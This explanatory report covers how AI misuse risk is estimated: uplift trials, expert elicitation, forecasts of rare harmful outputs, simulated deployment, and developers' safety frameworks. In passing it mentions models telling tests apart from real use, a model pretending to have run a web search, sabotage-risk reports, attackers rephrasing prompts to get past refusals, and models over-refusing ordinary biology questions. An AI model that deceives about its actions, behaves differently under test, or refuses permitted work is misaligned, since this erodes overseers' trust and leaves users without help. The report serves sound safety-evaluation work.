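Someone who is good at one step is often good at the others, as in the Active Site trial. Suppose half the attackers in the example have an 80% chance of completing each step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the stronger half complete all six steps 26% of the time and the weaker half almost never do. The overall success rate is therefore about 13%, more than eight times the original 1.6%.

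Now suppose AI gives everyone an 80% chance of success at two of the steps. The average chance at those steps again rises from 50% to 80%, but the overall success rate rises only from 13.1% to 13.2%, because the competent attackers gain nothing and the others still face four steps that they usually fail. The same average gains at the same two steps can therefore more than double the expected harm or leave it almost unchanged, depending on which attackers improve.

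### The average user and the most capable users

In another invented case, 1,000 people attempt an attack. Of these, 990 have a 0.1% chance of success and 10 have a 10% chance:

- 990 × 0.001 = 0.99 expected successes
- 10 × 0.1 = 1 expected success

The ten most capable people contribute about as much as everyone else combined. The average chance of success is 0.2%, which describes neither group well.

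A trial could easily miss the ten. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. If researchers drew 110 people at random from the 1,000 and gave half of them a model, the half with the model would include none of the ten more than half the time. Real misuse trials can't draw from the right population at all, because researchers have to recruit students or professionals to stand in for attackers.

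On the other hand, the skilled few may need the model least, because they already know much of what it could tell them and have less room to improve. A 10% chance of success can rise at most tenfold, while a 0.1% chance could rise a thousandfold. If a model raised the larger group's chance to 0.5% and the ten people's chance to 11%, the larger group would account for about five of the six expected successes, so average users would be the right people to test in a trial.

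An estimate of harm also depends on how many people have both the skill and the motive to carry out an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This suggests that very few people with the skill want to use it for that purpose.

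Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give the skill to carry out a mass-casualty attack to people who already have the motive. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he argues that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions were easy, one of them would eventually do it. Suppose one adult in 100,000 would attempt such an attack if they could. That would be three people among 300,000 trained biologists, and 1,000 among 100 million adults. The rarity of past attacks is mostly evidence about the smaller group.

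The argument depends on AI helping average people with every difficult step, and some of those steps are outside the laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the chemical but did not work out how to release it effectively. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side of weapons development less well than the laboratory side. Amodei also expects AI to let experts cause destruction on a larger scale. In the formula, this would increase the damage per success, which trials with novices don't measure.

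### Ability at release and ability years later

Most trials measure only how well people can use AI for a task now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to know how well people would do with the same model a few years after its release, once they had become much better at using AI. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that people often confuse the two.

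Another practitioner, who works at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Suppose that in the six-step attack, AI raises the chance of success at each of the two steps from 50% to 60% at release, and to 80% two years later, when users are more skilled. The chance that the whole attack succeeds would be 2.3% at release and 4% two years later, so even a perfectly run trial at release would miss most of the eventual increase.

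Giving participants more practice makes a trial more informative about later use of a model, but it can't reproduce tools and methods that don't exist yet. Defences may also improve in the meantime, so later use won't necessarily cause more harm. Later use matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

A trial also covers only the route to harm that its designers chose. The practitioner who distinguished the two questions warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. In the formula, each route needs its own calculation, and the total harm is the sum of the results.

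### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

An estimate of harm needs a number for each quantity in the formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose getting these numbers by asking experts what a given benchmark score would mean for attackers. Their version of the formula splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

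The researchers at SaferAI start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. They list the steps the attackers must complete, then use past incidents, statistics and expert review to estimate what each quantity would be if the attackers didn't use AI. They then choose a benchmark with tasks that resemble each step and rank those tasks by difficulty.

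Next, the researchers ask experts how likely attackers with full access to a model are to complete a given step if task X is the hardest the model can solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve that links benchmark performance to the attackers' chance of success, so the researchers can estimate that chance for a new model without asking the experts again.

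For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group, then revise them privately. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible annual losses.

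The method partly accounts for dependence between steps, because experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming that the previous step succeeded. It also accounts for alternative routes. If an attacker can try two independent ways of getting into a network, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75%.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, says the method relies on expert judgement because many AI risks have no precedent to supply data. It adds that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already estimates the risks of nuclear power plants this way. But the paper also says that evaluations and uplift trials should eventually replace some of the experts' opinions.

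### How uncertain the estimates are

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

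In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher again for a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Cyber scores have risen a lot since late 2025, so these higher estimates are probably closer to the present risk.

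In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected losses. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the estimates without AI. This lowered the averages, so at least part of the apparent reduction came from the method.

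In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% below another's, their product is 0.3^3, or about 3%, of the other's. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

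The human experts also disagreed with one another about these quantities, more so when the benchmark task was harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The experts' ranges leave out some sources of error. The calculation does not account for the possibility that more people will attack as their chance of success rises. The ranges describe uncertainty about average losses rather than the full spread of losses, so the method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage. If testers have underestimated what a model can do, the risk estimate for every scenario that uses the test result will be too low, and adding more scenarios would not correct the error.

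The gaps in records of past attacks also matter because the formula uses the numbers of both failed and successful attempts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results useful for showing where experts disagree and what further evidence would most reduce the uncertainty.

Numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong, unlike a claim that AI "significantly" increases risk. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in a particular kind of attack once AI solves all of one benchmark's tasks. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for security companies to see in their records. But finding it would not prove that AI was the cause, and the same is true of the recent rise in exploited flaws.

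### Forecasts of biological risk

Too few biological attacks have occurred to estimate each part of the formula from data, so researchers have asked experts for the overall probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had gained particular abilities.

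| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A 0.3% annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths amounts to at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance amounts to at least 1,500.

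Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% risk estimate may not apply to this result, because they may have imagined AI reaching this score along with many other advances, such as being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. If the score came without those advances, it would be a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

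The table suggests the estimates are rough. Enabling half of non-experts to make a virus is far more dangerous than scoring high on a written test, yet its median estimate was slightly lower.

The institute's later survey, for the Active Site trial, also had a median of 0.3% at first, although o3 had already reached the virologists' level. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later survey had a different mix of participants and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The trial's results lowered the median slightly. Parry and colleagues report a similar fall, from 0.18% to 0.10%, among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately.

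The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. Before the results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The evidence may have persuaded them, but people also tend to move towards a group's view when they see it.

The forecasters also considered a tenfold rise, from 5% to 50%, in the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks with AI. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. This is roughly the increase we would expect if a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest did not change. That split is plausible because the forecasts also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists.

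Waiting to see whether such an epidemic occurs will not settle these disagreements soon. The chance of a decade without one would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and 86% if it were 1.5%.

### Forecasting what a model will output

Researchers can check predictions much sooner if they forecast what a model will write instead of what people will do with it. An evaluation may use a thousand questions, while a popular model answers billions, so a harmful answer that never appears in testing can still appear after release.

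In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to predict rare harmful answers. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a question it almost always refuses has a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers estimate this chance for each question in a test set. They then measure how quickly the highest chances grow as the set gets larger, and extend that pattern to much larger numbers of questions.

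Let p be the chance that the riskiest question in a set of n gets a harmful answer. The method assumes that −log p (using natural logarithms) shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. In an invented example, if −log p is 10 for 100 questions and 7 for 1,000, the factor is 0.7.

| Questions (n) | −log p | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
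| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 1 in 130 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 31 |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no harmful answers. But the pattern suggests that a set of 100,000 questions would include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 31 tries.

Small chances also add up across questions. If 100,000 questions each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be about 63%.

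The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the result. In their main test of the riskiest question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten is rough, but it can help a developer tell a remote possibility from a likely one.

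Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a rough sign that an answer would be useful. Jones and colleagues also assumed that questions asked after release would resemble the test questions. Attackers change their questions when a model refuses, so the risk could be higher than the forecast.

### Simulating a release

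A more direct approach is to test a new model on what people asked its predecessor. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks whether the reply contains prohibited content or other bad behaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast for the released model, and they run the same checks on real conversations after release to see how accurate it was.

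One study used about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

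Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of bad behaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's also gave a good forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. It was more useful when behaviour changed, beating the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

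The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

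The simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of simulated conversations, roughly the same share as for real ones.

The method is much weaker for rare misuse. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. People planning serious crimes would also have good reason to avoid being in the data, which came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models and left out temporary chats and use through other companies' software.

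Both methods predict a model's outputs rather than the harm that results. A forecast of ten harmful answers per million does not show how many of those answers are correct, how many reach someone who wants to hurt people, or whether that person could act on them. Such a forecast could help estimate one quantity in the expected-harm formula, how often attackers get past a model's refusals, but the other quantities would have to come from other sources.

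### Political persuasion and exposure

Political persuasion is a simpler case where researchers have tried to estimate a model's real-world effect from its output. Most experiments require participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot, whereas a real campaign first has to get people to do so.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude models to videos, including real campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, a chatbot and a teacher's video each added about 13 percentage points to support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees. More than half of the measured effect on attitudes remained after five weeks. Neither experiment produced consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the videos.

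The number of people a chatbot persuades depends on how many people talk to it. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk to a chatbot and 1% of them finish the conversation. If the chatbot persuades 13% of those who finish, it persuades 1,300 people, whereas applying the 13% to everyone invited would give 130,000. Even the lower figure is right only if people who choose to talk to a political chatbot are as easy to persuade as paid study participants.

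Chen and colleagues estimated that reaching and persuading a real voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns can buy advertising for millions of people much more easily than they can get millions to talk to a chatbot. The researchers therefore concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy through persuasion, though they expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

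Models have become more persuasive since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. This increases the effect on each person who takes part, but a campaign still has to get people to start the conversation.

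## How should developers and governments use these figures?

Developers mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds, a simpler method than estimating expected harm. A capability threshold is an ability, named in advance, that would be dangerous without safeguards. Developers test whether a new model is below the threshold, and if the tests can't show that it is, they add safeguards before release or hold the model back.

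The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common tests for this purpose. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. A threat simulation assessment has people carry out a harmless version of a large part of an attack with and without the model, as Active Site did.

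Comparing a model with an older one takes little effort, but the result is only as reliable as the earlier judgement of the older model, and the comparison can miss a new kind of ability. A bottleneck assessment depends on experts having picked the right bottleneck. A threat simulation doesn't need that assumption, but it takes much longer.

Developers also need a safety margin because models can improve between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests. When a model crosses one, the company's Safety Advisory Group can treat the model as dangerous or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial.

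### What three companies' frameworks require

OpenAI's framework is the most specific about elicitation. It says testers should approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get from the model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further. Even then, OpenAI regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get from the model later.

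Google DeepMind says it seeks to test the systems people are likely to build with a model, and accepts that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its testers do. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no standard for elicitation. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

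A written standard makes lapses easier to find. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its tests against an earlier version of its policy and found that some did not use basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

The table compares the wording on elicitation and on whose ability counts for biological and chemical weapons.

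| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | No standard in the main text | "best presently-available scaffolds", almost no refusals | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" |
| Whose ability counts first | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
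| Compared with | The best AI models of 2023 (for novel weapons) | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

OpenAI uses "novice" to mean someone who knows more than the word suggests. Most of Amazon's participants had taken at least one relevant college course, so they fit this definition better than the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study. Google DeepMind instead describes attackers by their resources, so its wording could cover a trained scientist with little money.

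Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds for novel weapons. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A trial with students provides very little evidence about whether a model has reached that level.

The fixed comparisons in the last row prevent a series of small gains from going unnoticed. But all three companies allow comparisons with competitors later, when they decide how much protection is enough. Google DeepMind considers the added risk of a release likely to be low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's board and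 an independent trust must approve a risk report in which such reasoning plays a major role. Each decision could be sensible by itself while the total risk keeps rising.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown to"

A developer that says it cannot rule out a dangerous ability has not shown that the model has it. The statement could apply whether the chance that the model is dangerous is 5% or 95%. Anthropic used "cannot rule out" as its standard in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards after tests that included a small planning trial.

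OpenAI applied both standards to its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

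On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that, after more tests, the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

If OpenAI had waited for the stronger finding, its staff would have worked with the model under looser controls for another 25 days. But the precaution disrupted training and added expense. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of the separate break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

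Ruling out that a model has reached a capability threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those judgements alone. As benchmarks become too easy, more decisions are likely to depend on arguments of this kind.

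### Results with and without safeguards

A test with safeguards off describes an open-weight model more closely than a hosted one. Google DeepMind notes that releasing a model's weights may let people remove safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The test can understate what an open-weight model will do, because users can also train it further.

For a hosted model, the same test shows what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. Suppose 5% of attackers would complete some task without a model and 25% would complete it with an unrestricted one. If the model is hosted and one attacker in ten gets past its safeguards, the overall success rate is 7%:

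0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

If the weights are public, the rate could be the full 25%. The 7% figure is also unreliable, because the attackers who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the rest, and a published bypass method could quickly raise their share from one in ten to nine in ten.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the incident is better evidence of what a model can do without safeguards than of what OpenAI's customers could have done.

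*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after adding safeguards. A model with weak safeguards may look safe only because it isn't yet capable of much harm, and those weak safeguards will become a problem in a more capable successor. If a company publishes only the results with safeguards on, outsiders can't tell how bad it would be if those safeguards failed.

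Researchers at the non-profit FAR AI surveyed company reports on models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's report on o1 gave results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and gave none with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and Alibaba did the same for Qwen-2.5. Meta wrote only one sentence, saying it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Practice has changed since then. Amazon's 2026 study, for instance, reported radiological uplift and then a retest with new protections.

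Bowen and colleagues also tested four models themselves. They measured the models' knowledge with a benchmark of chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
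| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar results in the first column, and three of the models have similar results in the second, so a reader needs both columns to see that GPT-4o is both knowledgeable and compliant. The exercise is better as a demonstration of the reporting method than as a measure of risk, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer. They recommend giving government institutes access to models without safeguards so that someone outside the company can check its results.

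### The case for acting on best-case results

Best-case results overstate what most people would achieve, but there are good reasons to act on them. One is that the harm may be irreversible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that industries such as aviation became safer gradually by learning from accidents, whereas a biological attack or similar disaster might leave little chance to learn.

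The probability of danger that justifies safeguards depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent. In a hypothetical example, safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work they block. If the model is dangerous, it adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year in expected harm. The safeguards would prevent half of that harm, or $500 million a year, so they are worth having if the model has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

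In the earlier example of a model that failed a test, the chance that it was dangerous anyway was about 2% after strong elicitation and 14% after weak elicitation. Given these figures, the developer could do without the safeguards only if the elicitation was strong.

The conclusion also depends on how severe the harm is. If the disaster would cost $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, the safeguards would save only $5 million a year and would not be worth $50 million even if the model were certainly dangerous. Taking precautions on weak evidence is therefore easier to defend for pandemics than for ordinary fraud.

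Timing is another reason. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Developers could wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its stricter requirements slow its releases. But a company that delays every model for a trial loses a lot of business to competitors that don't.

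Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti estimates that teams of engineers spent months on recent filters against weapons-related requests. A developer that starts only after a trial has found uplift would have to withdraw its model or leave it poorly protected until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI plans to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

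### The case against

The main drawback of precaution is that it blocks legitimate work. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged this drawback in Astra, whose limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. METR mentions models that refuse to answer ordinary scientific questions in biology. Blocking legitimate work will do more harm as models become more useful to scientists.

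Developers can reduce mistaken refusals by giving vetted users fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does by exempting some trusted users from its filters. This helps large institutions more than students or volunteer maintainers of free software, who may find it harder to prove who they are and why they need access. Righetti proposes introducing safeguards early, so that developers can use customers' complaints to reduce mistaken refusals before the safeguards are urgently needed.

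False alarms are common when a test is easier than the real attack. In the earlier example, a model that passed the test had only about a 37% chance of being able to help, so about 63% of such warnings would be wrong. A mistaken warning about a hosted model is fairly easy to correct, because the developer can loosen the safeguards after further tests. The mistake is more serious if it leads a developer to cancel an open-weight release that would have been harmless.

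Critics can also point out that the evidence that models have added to actual harm is weak. Active Site found no significant effect on novices' success at its core laboratory tasks, and forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results. When deciding how strong safeguards must be, Google DeepMind may consider this kind of evidence, such as how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

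This objection is weakest for rare disasters. Active Site's trial tested models from mid-2025 and could not rule out a doubling of novices' success, and a few years without a catastrophe would be likely even if the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year. The objection is stronger when a restriction also weakens defence. Attackers in autumn 2026 used free tools and cheap open models to exploit simple weaknesses, so limits on a leading hosted model would have done little to stop them and may have kept some of their targets from finding those weaknesses first. Best-case results therefore give developers a stronger case for restricting help with pathogens than for restricting defensive security work.

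### Trials twice a year

Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposes a compromise in his post for METR. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model, and researchers would run an in-depth trial of several models together, perhaps twice a year, to check what the benchmark scores mean. If a trial found more uplift than the benchmarks had suggested, developers would tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

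The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, more than the Virology Capabilities Test but less than LAB-Bench. Testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model at little extra cost, but Righetti points out that most benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models overtake experts. Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at Active Site's price, which AI companies could share. Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a large study, harder to find than money.

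The proposal applies only to releases that can be reversed to a meaningful degree. A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model after a bad result, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so such a model would need its trial, or some other strong evidence, first. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

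Even the release of a hosted model may be harder to reverse than this suggests. In AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same holds in biology, people may already be able to download a similar model by the time a trial reports, six months after the hosted model's release. Restricting the hosted model would still help, but much less. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in 2026, so researchers would also need to publish faster.

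A regular trial is most useful if developers decide beforehand what result would change their safeguards. Righetti gives the example of a 15-percentage-point gain, whose implications would be clearer now that Active Site has established how well novices do without AI.

### Details a reader needs

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge, above the human average of 40%. This result could be alarming or almost meaningless, depending on details that such reports often leave out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting these details, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The table applies some of the standard's main requirements to the 60% figure.

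| Detail | Why it matters for the 60% |
|---|---|
| Ability and threat model the test relates to | The knowledge may not be what attackers lack |
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were on | Refusals may have lowered the score |
| Prompts, tools and other elicitation | Stronger elicitation might have produced 80% |
| Who the human participants were and how they worked | The 40% could come from specialists or from hurried students |
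| Number of questions and runs, with a margin of error | With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 74% |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | Without this, a company can explain away any score |

Under the standard, companies should also say how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

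Small undocumented changes can make results impossible to compare. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its report on o3. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who don't know about the change would wrongly compare the score with those from the multiple-choice version.

STREAM covers how companies report benchmarks, mainly in chemistry and biology. A company could follow it perfectly and still run a poor test. STREAM discusses trials with people mostly in an appendix of preliminary guidance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, gives 33 guidelines for such trials, based on five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, sound statistics, and openness.

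The guidelines also set a P value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI caused an effect. Like Amazon's decision rule, this stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 0.05 has about a 50% chance at 0.005. The guidelines also ask researchers to report the range of effects that the data allow, which helps readers judge a claim that a model gives no uplift.

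### How well companies comply

The most detailed assessment of company frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

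The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. A reader of such a framework can't predict what the company will do when a test gives a worrying result.

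These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, as the researchers acknowledge. The 54% is a fairer target than 100%, because at least one company had already made each commitment needed to reach it.

All three frameworks compared above have since changed or are due to change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, finds it better overall, partly because it adds lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm. The review also finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, and by November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

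Anthropic's changes are harder to rate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Every three to six months, it now publishes a risk report that must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Readers see more of the company's reasoning than before but have fewer fixed commitments to hold it to. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information.

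Governments have started to make developers' frameworks enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. If a company promises only "appropriate" elicitation, it is hard to show that it broke the promise. Regulators could check compliance much more easily if companies had to state the token budget, the tools, the safeguards in place and the score that would trigger action.
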